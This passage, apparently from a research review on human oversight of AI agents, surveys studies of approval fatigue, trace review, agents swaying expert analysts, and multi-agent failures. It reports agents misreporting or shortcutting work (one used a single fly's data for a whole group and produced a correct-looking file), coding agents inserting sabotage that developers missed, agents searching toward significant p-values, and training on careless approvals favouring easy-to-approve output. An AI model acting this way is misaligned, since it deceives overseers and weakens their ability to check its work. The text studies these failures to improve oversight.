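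Showing people fewer prompts did not raise the catch rate. In another group, a model approved eight actions by itself and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the job. These participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the people who had seen all 18 prompts. This suggests that cutting the number of prompts is not enough, though it does not refute the fatigue explanation, because a session of 18 prompts may be too short to tire anyone.

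A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised. People in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including those who let the most through.

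### Reviewing finished work

A developer who switches off the prompts can still check the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft Research, tested how well this works in three studies. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser and whose trace includes screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

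The first study is one of the few in which participants ran several tasks at once, in this case three. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts at it gave a wrong answer. For six participants, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to an order, although the basket contained two.

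Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter ways of presenting it. Participants judged finished answers, some right and some wrong.

| Display | What it emphasised | Wrong answers caught | Right answers recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The sequence of steps | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | A written explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
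| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The display that followed the agent's process most closely was the worst at exposing errors. Each display had its own set of tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. The researchers still found the pattern clear enough to build their final design around the specification. They linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the full trace and highlighted the evidence in the screenshots.

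In the third study, 12 new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) with the original display and 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new one. The published averages are enough to work out where the two extra correct judgments came from.

| | Original display | New display |
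|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display did not help people catch more wrong answers. It made them about 40 seconds faster at catching one, but also more confident when they missed one. With the new display, participants were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they correctly rejected one, so a manager could not have used their confidence to decide which reviews to trust.

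The study had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement or decline. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the two displays. Several said they would not go to such trouble in everyday life. Even under these favourable conditions, participants accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

### How a reasonable process misleads

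Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". People often judge a colleague's work this way, and it makes some sense, because an answer deserves suspicion if the agent skipped an obvious step. Some participants caught errors by noticing skipped steps.

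Agents' mistakes are hard to catch because agents follow sensible plans whether they succeed or fail. The plan for the aquarium question is to find the daily price and the price of a pass, multiply and subtract. An agent that guesses the child's price follows the same plan as one that finds it, so a summary of the steps looks the same in both cases.

Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and the agent's process looks sensible for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. If a reviewer sees that the process looks sensible, the chance that the answer is wrong is still about 28%. She has spent several minutes and learned almost nothing, though she probably feels reassured. Now suppose she uses a check that 95% of right answers pass but only 5% of wrong ones do. If the answer passes, the chance that it is wrong drops to about 2%. A check is therefore worth making if wrong answers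 tend to fail it, whether or not it feels convincing.

The evidence in a trace has a similar weakness, because the agent chose what to look at. In one task from the first study, the agent had to collect every tuna appetizer recipe from a cooking website. Its usual mistake was not scrolling down to the site's appetizer section. A reviewer could check every recipe it collected, find them all genuine, and not notice that others were missing. A participant in the second study complained that citations force the reader to think along the path the agent took.

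In the third study, the display put a green check mark next to a requirement whenever the agent's trace marked it as complete, whether or not it was. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the extra confidence.

The list of assumptions worked differently, by letting people apply knowledge they already had. For the aquarium, it might include that the family does not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. The agent cannot know this, but the family does. Participants praised this feature and used it to find errors. In the shop, the developer would learn more from the line "Assumed that addresses without a postcode could be skipped" than from an accurate account of how the migration went.

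These errors were all accidental. In an experiment that Long and colleagues cite, most developers also missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their work.

### What the laboratory's checks missed

The participants in Microsoft's studies had only minutes to work and no special knowledge of the tasks. Passi and Singh observed people with far more time and expertise, in a computational biology laboratory where scientists and engineers test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, runs an agent, and then examines the output, the trace and any failures. Passi and Singh use the team's experience to study three kinds of oversight: auditing work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering the agent beforehand.

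**Auditing.** In one task, the agent had video data of fruit flies while a small light turned on and off. It had to compare their speed with the light on and off by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file whose numbers fell within the range the team had set as correct. When the team later checked its method, they found that it had used one fly to stand in for the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the average.

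An auditor who checked only the output would have accepted this result and kept accepting the method on other data until a fly with unusual speeds gave a wrong answer. Unlike the aquarium error, this one produced no wrong number to find. Passi and Singh conclude that an audit has to cover the agent's steps as well as its result. They warn against asking the agent to explain those steps, because its explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

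The shop developer's plan to compare the number of addresses before and after the migration has the same weakness. If the database worker replaced each address it couldn't read with a copy of the customer's billing address, the count would still match. A better check would draw a few dozen customers at random, including some with unusual addresses, and compare the old and new entries word for word.

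**Monitoring.** Another task was to classify each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, looked at a plot of the left and right front legs instead of trying to follow the agent's every step. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't move in opposite directions, something has already gone wrong. He could also see the speed of the leg and the cutoff that separated stance from swing. He learned more from two or three seconds of data than he would have from a log of the agent's commands.

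But the plot could look right even when the labels were wrong. The agent moves data between Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1. If it overlooks this difference, every label shifts by one video frame, but the code runs without errors and the legs still alternate. Ryo knew about this problem in advance. Somebody who did not would have had no reason to look for it, and such a small shift would be hard to see on any plot of the whole movement. It would show up if the agent first had to label a short clip in which a person had already marked the exact frame where a foot lands.

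The team also disagreed about how much to specify in the instructions. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the output format. A maximal prompt added the intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Less guidance let the agent choose its own method, which left room for errors like the single fly. More guidance reduced the room for error, but one researcher worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent's success would really be the scientists' own.

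A smuggled solution is no problem for people who only want the work done. But writing every detail takes the time that the agent was supposed to save, and they have to think of the details first. Steering also cannot rule out a mistake that nobody has foreseen. Ryo had expected the minimal prompt to use more computing because the agent would explore more, but in a small trial in this laboratory the maximal prompt used more, and the minimal one did slightly worse.

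The study covers a single team's work, draws on meetings and conversations, and doesn't measure how often any check fails. The team was building tests for agents, so it was looking harder for failures than most users would. That makes the near miss with the single fly more worrying, because the specialists' first check, a comparison with the correct answer, missed it, and most users have no correct answer to compare with.

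### Mistakes that agents correct themselves

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people would waste much of their effort if they watched agents more closely and stepped in at the first sign of trouble, because agents correct many of their own errors. The study used ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 traces of single agents using web browsers, documents, spreadsheets and other programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725 (52%) without help.

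Correction was usually quick, taking a median of two steps for agents working with desktop programs and browsers and three for agents working only on websites. In one trace, an agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at the next step and had reopened the airline's website three steps later.

A person who stepped in at every error would have done so 1,403 times, and the agents would have fixed more than half of those errors anyway. At $4 per interruption, as in the earlier example, stepping in would have cost about $5,600, including about $2,900 for errors the agents would have fixed.

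People could avoid many of these interruptions by waiting a few steps before they intervene. But some corrections took as many as 78 steps, so a short wait would not always show whether an agent will correct its own error. Waiting also suits only work that can be undone, since an agent can't unsend an email even if it notices the mistake immediately.

Most of the harm from agents' errors comes from the ones they don't correct. When an agent corrected all of its errors, it completed the task 60% of the time. When it corrected only some, it completed the task 18% of the time, no better than the 21% when it corrected none. One uncorrected error was often enough to make the task fail. If a supervisor could tell which errors an agent wouldn't correct, she would therefore do best to deal with those and ignore the rest.

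Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It identified between 59% and 75% of the errors from which the agent would not recover, depending on the language model behind the agent, and did better than five other methods. The researchers did not test whether stepping in at the predicted moments would have helped.

The share of their own errors that agents correct also depends on the model. On the desktop tasks it was 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model from the same company. Agents built on the models of late 2026 may well correct more. If so, stepping in at every error becomes even more wasteful, and the errors that remain will probably be ones the agent cannot recognise. For example, if an agent has wrongly classed a few hundred addresses as invalid, its trace shows no error for it to correct.

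### Several agents at once

None of these studies measured how often one person catches mistakes across a connected team of agents, and the closest evidence is indirect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found tracking changes across files, sessions or agents very or extremely demanding, making it one of the hardest parts of supervision. The Microsoft participants who ran three tasks at once missed errors, but the study had no comparison group that ran one task at a time.

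Approval fatigue may make a team of agents harder to oversee than a single agent. Anthropic's testers refused only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 approval prompts. A developer whose agent asks for approval 15 times in an afternoon stays well below that number, but with four such agents she receives 60 prompts. If fatigue depends on the total number of prompts she has answered from all her agents, each agent she adds makes her worse at reviewing the others' requests.

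A person who checks several agents' work also has more chances to miss a flaw. Suppose each of the shop's three workers delivers one piece of work with a serious flaw, and the developer has a 54% chance of catching each one, the same rate at which Microsoft's participants caught wrong answers. If her chances are independent, she catches all three only 16% of the time. They might not be independent. Finding the coding worker's flaw may lead her to look harder at the database, or she may run out of time and let the rest through.

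## Do people keep their own judgment when they work with agents?

Many choices in the developer's migration have no answer that everyone would agree on, unlike a flaw, which anyone who later found it would recognize. If a customer typed "flat 3, 12 mill lane", the database worker can keep the address as typed, which respects what the customer wrote, or rewrite it in a standard format, which makes delivery labels tidier. If the worker rewrites it and the developer goes along, she has not missed an error, but the decision may not have been hers.

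Usage data suggest that people keep the larger decisions. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a classifier read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Transcripts show less about why users made these decisions, and a user may only have agreed to what the agent had just suggested. In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial that tested this.

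### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to work out whether an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and whether the cooperative should extend or end it. All had experience in causal inference, which uses data to separate causes from coincidences, and each worked with one agent, Claude Code.

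The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and decision, and the analysts did not know this. The agent then made the best honest case for its option. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agent had instructions not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

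*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and Obozrevatel's news report *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the share of analysts who chose the one their agent favoured.

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
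| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels, or compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

On average, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. They would have matched the agent half the time even if they had ignored it, so its influence was smaller than 86% suggests, but still very large. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it (86% against 14%). We would expect this result if the coin that set the agent's preference settled 72% of the decisions and the analysts' own inclinations settled the other 28%, agreeing with the agent half the time.

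Among analysts who had already taken a side before the agent argued for one, 60% switched when the agent favoured the other side, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. So the agent also influenced people who already had an opinion.

The agent had less influence over the final recommendation, where a coin flip again set its preference. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. In their main analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069), meaning that chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time. By this stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's benefit and could compare it with the cooperative's threshold, a productivity gain of 3–4%.

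But that estimate depended on the earlier decisions. For example, if the programme raised yield per hectare by 5% but yield per dollar by only 2%, because it also raised costs, the choice of measure would more or less decide the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' assigned preferences on the analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

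The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this. Afterwards, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though this group had followed the agent about as closely as everyone else. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. This fits the earlier evidence that people's sense of agency is a poor guide to how much control they have. The Transmitter describes a similar older experiment in which researchers altered the listed prices of houses. The prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents mostly denied it.

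Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who had one, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. Because the 11 chose this themselves and had less experience on average, the agent may not explain the difference. Still, an agent may well prevent mistakes while taking over judgment calls, and a company that counts only mistakes would see just the benefit.

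Herdağdelen and colleagues studied a single task in one profession, with one model (Claude Opus 4.8), and they deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect. An agent in ordinary use may push its preferences less. The cooperative was also fictional. A real analyst often knows what the client cares about and would normally use that knowledge to choose between two sound methods. The trial may therefore overstate how much analysts would defer at work. It also can't show how people defer to a team of agents.

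### What it costs to defer when both options are reasonable

Most of the analysts would apparently have accepted the opposite case if the coin had landed the other way. In the terms of meaningful human control, the analysis tracked the coin more closely than it tracked the analyst's reasons. The analysts could reply that they heard a good argument and reasonably accepted it, and TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* is right that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument is not the same as giving up one's independence. But each analyst heard a full case for only one option.

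For one analysis the harm may be small, since the client gets a defensible answer either way. The client is worse off when the analyst knew something relevant and did not use it. If the cooperative's members were short of cash, for example, yield per dollar would matter more to them than yield per hectare, and the agent might not know that.

The problem is worse when many people use the same model. Suppose ten teams study the same programme with agents that all favour yield per hectare. If each team accepts the agent's choice 86% of the time, all ten will use that measure about 22% of the time. If they instead chose independently between two measures with even odds, all ten would agree about once in 500 times. Someone who reads ten matching studies would probably count them as ten separate confirmations, even though the agreement came from one model's preference.

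Real agents' preferences are not random, which can make them worse. When Nesta, a British innovation foundation, tested an AI analyst, the agent's method depended on the programming language it used. It reported effects on individuals in R and effects on the whole population in Python, because the popular software libraries in each language differ. Neither method is wrong, but the agent's choice did not come from the research question. In another reanalysis, modelling choices changed the main result by up to 100%. Nesta's human analysts had found that the data violated core assumptions of the model, but the agent did not find this in any of its runs.

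Agents can also favour striking results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) had agents reanalyse Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage and compared each choice the agents made with the alternatives. The p-values they reported bunched just below 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance, mostly because the agents had searched through different analyses. An analyst who accepts such choices one by one could end up with a result that looks stronger than the data justify, even if she could defend each choice. The subject matter can affect an agent's analysis too. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents received identical numbers under different labels, such as election data from the United States or from Venezuela, and some agents worked differently depending on the label.

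With several agents, the developer may never see the argument for a decision. In the trial, the agent made its argument to the analyst, who could object. In the shop, the database worker could choose the address format and not mention it in its final message. If all four agents run on the same model, the testing worker may well prefer the same format and see no reason to question it.

### Unfair recommendations and automation bias

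Some choices look reasonable one at a time but are wrong as a pattern, as with the AI secretary that kept turning away students. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight corrects such patterns. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions using AI recommendations. The recommendations came from either a generic system that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from.

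Overseers correct a biased system only if they reject its biased advice more often than its sound advice. Suppose a lending system recommends men in 70 of every 100 cases, when a fair system would recommend them in 50. If overseers let the system decide 55 of those cases and decide the other 45 fairly themselves, men are chosen in 61. The overseers have reduced the bias without noticing it, and deciding those 45 cases by coin flip would have the same effect on average.

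In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals' choices matched their own preferences about as closely with an AI system as without one. In that sense they kept their own judgment, but this did not protect applicants from discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias but left nationality bias in place. The report therefore recommends going beyond human checks. The experiment tested systems that only make recommendations, and each person worked with one system.

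Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Researchers usually measure it with questions that have right answers. According to TecnoAndroid, Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro gave 3,132 people hard questions that they could decline to answer, along with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. People became much less willing to say "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestions, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

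Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that this approach can't detect deference on judgment calls, because those have no wrong answer for a person to accept. An analyst could show no automation bias on such tests and still leave every judgment call to her agent.

### When does a person improve on the AI?

When a task has a right answer, a person with the final say can make an AI system's results better or worse. Suppose a system chooses between two options and is right in 90 of 100 cases. Each time the person overrides it, she either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so she improves the results only if more than half of her overrides are corrections. If she overrides ten cases at random, the system will have been right in about nine of them, and the number of correct answers will drop from 90 to about 82.

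A more accurate system is harder to improve on, because one that is right 98 times out of 100 leaves only two mistakes to find. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that more accurate AI also gives people less reason to make an effort, so they could do worse with the more accurate of two systems. Skilled people can do worse with a computer's help too. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer aid, in which the six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers when they had the aid.

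Expertise also seems to help. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, 15% of novices' sessions ended in a success that could be verified from the transcript, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the figures were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant could count as an expert without knowing how to program. A model rated both expertise and outcome from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link.

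People also keep more of their judgment in some settings than the analysts did. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an agent that drafts reports on alerts for a company's security staff. Staff who deleted its recommendation still reused a median of 94.2% of its draft, compared with 97.2% for those who kept the recommendation. They treated the writing and the verdict separately. Staff also usually made the decision when the agent did not reach a verdict. Of the 40 alerts it labeled uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless and left 12 uncertain. There is no proof that they decided correctly, since some of these verdicts are judgment calls.

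### How overseeing might wear people down

A person can override an agent well only if she understands the work, and supervising agents may gradually weaken that understanding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also co-wrote the Data Society primer on oversight.

The psychologist Bainbridge described the irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared when the machine fails and she has to step in.

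Part of the loss is in situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is currently happening. If the developer had written the migration herself, she would have run into addresses without a postcode on the first day. As a supervisor, she reads only that the migration is running. Situation awareness is harder to maintain with more agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week, so many build tools to monitor the agents instead. These workload figures don't measure how much the employees understand.

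The other part is skill. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* describes a randomised trial, sponsored by Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI assistance scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on finding and diagnosing errors, the skill an overseer needs most. The engineers with AI met fewer errors and so had less practice in fixing them. They were only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The quiz came straight after about an hour of learning, so it does not show what happens over years.

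Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which are even harder to check.

The evidence for these steps comes from quite different systems.

| Step in the argument | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
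| Operators lose skill and awareness as machines do more | Older automation, since Bainbridge in 1983 |
| Users take fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy | Chatbots |
| People think less critically when a model does the writing | AI writing tools, including early evidence of weaker brain connectivity |
| Experienced developers trust an agent's plan as a guide to what it will do and lose touch with the code | Coding agents, from research on developers and their own accounts |
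| Careless approvals train agents to produce output that is easy to approve | A prediction, drawn partly from research on flattering chatbots |

This evidence does not fully support the slogan. The engineers in the quiz trial learned less because an assistant did some of their work, which could happen whether or not they oversaw the assistant carefully. A developer who checks migrations thoroughly might even learn from them. The evidence better supports the claim that people lose skills they stop using, and that someone who mostly supervises agents will stop using many of them.

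### Remedies and how far researchers have tested them

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies of six kinds for developers of agents and for the organisations that use them.

| Kind of remedy | Example | What it might mean in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | People record their own view before they see the agent's | The developer writes down how to treat odd addresses before the worker proposes a rule |
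| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all its changes together | She reviews the whole migration at once |
| Monitoring of oversight | Managers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | The shop adds a faulty record to a test migration |
| Training | People regularly do the task without AI | She writes a small migration by hand every month |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Someone else takes over after two hours |
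| Role design | The overseer does not benefit from approving | A colleague without her deadline signs off the release |

These are proposals, and some have drawbacks. Planting errors and timing reviews are forms of workplace surveillance, and if managers set a target for review time, people may just wait before they click. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

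The analysts' trial indirectly tests whether recording a view first protects people's judgment. Of the analysts who had taken a side before the agent argued against it, 40% kept their view, which is far from full protection. However, these analysts had not necessarily written down their reasons, and they may have differed from the rest, since nobody had assigned them to state a view. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose going further, by having agents present the case for both options and by deciding explicitly which decisions people must make themselves.

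Telling an agent to push back may not be enough. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an agent challenged people in about 1% of its turns whether or not its instructions asked it to. Instructions that anyone could check from the output, such as a limit on the length of replies, did change its behaviour. Turner's idea of using an instruction file to make the agent state its choices and explain why an analyst might choose differently could therefore work best as a concrete requirement. For example, "List each choice that could change the result, with the alternative" is easier to check than "question my assumptions".

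The way people use the assistant may also matter. In the trial with 52 engineers, those who asked only conceptual questions or asked for explanations of the code scored 65–86% on the quiz, while those who handed over the whole task scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to work, so the ones who asked questions may already have been keener to learn.

### Will the problem solve itself?

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Their reply shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to do it. Experienced Claude Code users did change their habits, from approving every action to interrupting when necessary, though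 that does not show whether they kept the skills to interrupt well.

Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary but argue that a tired reader can't use a good explanation and that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. Microsoft's test of a new display supports their argument, because participants accepted as many wrong answers as before and felt surer of their decisions.

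Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to oversee them. They argue that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's approval can't produce such agents if people approve carelessly. Judgment calls would be a further difficulty even with well-aligned agents. The agents in the analysts' trial were told to argue honestly and give way to contrary evidence, which is roughly how one would want an aligned agent to behave. A coin flip still decided most of the analysis, because honesty and accuracy did not determine whether the cooperative should care more about its land or its money.

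## Can people see failures that arise between agents?

A developer who caught every worker's mistakes and made every judgment call herself could still release an address feature that doesn't work. If one worker calls a column "address" and another calls it "delivery_address", the fault is the mismatch between their work, which can't be found in any one trace.

### How sound agents add up to a failure

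Information can be lost when one agent hands work to another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a case in which the agent operating a phone app did not tell its supervising agent what username format the app required. The supervising agent did not ask, and after several failed logins it marked the task as incomplete, although the missing detail was already in the system.

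An error can also pass from one agent to the next, so that later agents work carefully and still get the wrong answer. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example using the earlier question about presidents' birthplaces. A piece of code correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that pair ended up in the final answer.

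An error can seem better supported as it passes from one agent to another. Suppose the shop's coding worker guesses that every address has a postcode and writes this in the project notes. The testing worker reads the notes and makes up test addresses that all have postcodes, so the tests pass. The orchestrator now has a note, working code and passing tests that are consistent with each other, but all three are based on the same guess.

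Agents built on the same model can also make the same error separately, without one passing it to another. If the coding worker overlooks customers who live abroad, a testing worker built on the same model may well overlook them too, and their agreement then looks like confirmation that the code is correct.

Agents can influence one another without exchanging messages. If several shops use agents that set delivery charges based on competitors' charges, all the charges might gradually rise, even though nobody told the agents to cooperate and each charge looks reasonable on its own.

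### Ten handovers

A system can be much less reliable than any of its parts. Suppose a task passes through ten handovers, each of which succeeds 98% of the time. If the failures are independent and a single one ruins the result, the chance that the whole task succeeds is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If a system depends on ten handovers all succeeding, and each does so independently 98% of the time, the system fails almost one time in five. Yet a person who inspected one handover at random would find it sound 49 times out of 50. With twenty handovers, the system succeeds only 67% of the time. For a system with ten handovers to succeed 95% of the time, each handover would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

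Multi-agent systems often succeed despite errors along the way. In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) searched 1,828 runs of such systems for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. They found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones.

However, the agents rarely corrected one another's mistakes. The agent that made the error corrected or worked around it in about 35% of 3,044 such cases, and an orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%. Another worker repaired only 42 errors, or 1.4%. Most of the remaining errors were trivial, but 17.6% were carried into later work without being repaired. A language model found and classified the errors. Two people checked a sample of 73 labels and both accepted 64 of them, but they also noticed errors that the model had missed.

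### Why a second agent's check can fail

One remedy is to have a second agent check every handover. If the checker catches 90% of errors, and does so independently, the failure rate of each handover drops from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that ten handovers all succeed is 98%.

Now suppose both agents run on one model, and half of the errors are of a kind that this model doesn't recognise. The checker misses all of those and catches 90% of the rest. Each handover then fails 1.1% of the time, and the task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 98%. Adding more agents with the same blind spots could not lift the success rate above 90.4%, because they would all miss the same errors.

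Shared weaknesses have the opposite effect on the handovers. If a single weakness made all ten succeed or fail together, the task would succeed 98% of the time, because the failures would fall on the same few tasks. The 82% is therefore not a worst case. Shared weaknesses do, however, reduce the value of checks and of agreement among agents.

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree on the right answer 51.2% of the time and on the wrong one 0.8% of the time, so about 1.5% of unanimous answers are wrong. If they always give the same answer, 20% of unanimous answers are wrong, but the developer sees three agents agreeing in both cases.

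Some evidence suggests that copies of one model resemble each other in this way. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models diagnosed failed runs. Repeated answers from one model varied far less than answers from different models. Mixtures of three models also matched human experts better than any one model asked three times. On long runs, the mixtures scored 0.48 to 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match, and the best single model scored 0.44. However, two answers can agree because both are right. The task was also diagnosis, so the result does not show how often agents share errors in ordinary work.

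Different agents can also talk each other into a false consensus. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes case studies of agents that estimate probabilities together. In one group, a round of mutual criticism suppressed a minority view that was correct. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but they illustrate why a person would want to know what each agent answered before the discussion as well as what they agreed on.

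### What goes wrong in recorded runs

Cemri and colleagues produced the best-known classification of these failures, MAST, which sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. Human experts developed it from traces of seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. The full collection of traces contains 1,642.

| Group | Some of its failure modes | What it might look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
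| System design | An agent disobeys the task specification or repeats finished steps | The coding worker changes the checkout page, which the request had excluded |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or does not ask for clarification | The database worker picks a column name and does not pass it on |
| Verification | An agent checks nothing, or checks the wrong thing | The testing worker confirms that the address page loads but never saves an address |

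About a third of the failures were misalignments between agents. Verification failures often count as failures between agents too, because one agent is approving another's work. In one case, the checks on a chess program confirmed that it compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess, so a developer who saw "checks passed" would have learned very little.

A language model applied most of the labels. The systems ran on models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so the proportions may be quite different today. The agents in each system also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep private information, and it lists failures with no counterpart in MAST. For example, an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, or may find a partner only because of how a request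 was worded.

### Finding the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for studying how well people and models can identify where a failure began. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. "Responsible" here refers only to the agent that made this mistake, not to the person who should be held accountable for it.

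The work was slow, taking three experts 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled the doubtful ones by discussion.

In and colleagues suspected that discussion hides genuine disagreement, so they had three experts work separately through 289 failed runs and flag every step that contributed to the failure. Of all the steps that anyone flagged, all three experts flagged 16.2%, two flagged 27.8%, and only one flagged the remaining 56.1%. In and colleagues interpret this as a difference in perspective. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code. This is plausible, but the experts may also have missed steps, since a long run took each of them about half an hour to read. In either case, one reviewer's account of what went wrong would be incomplete.

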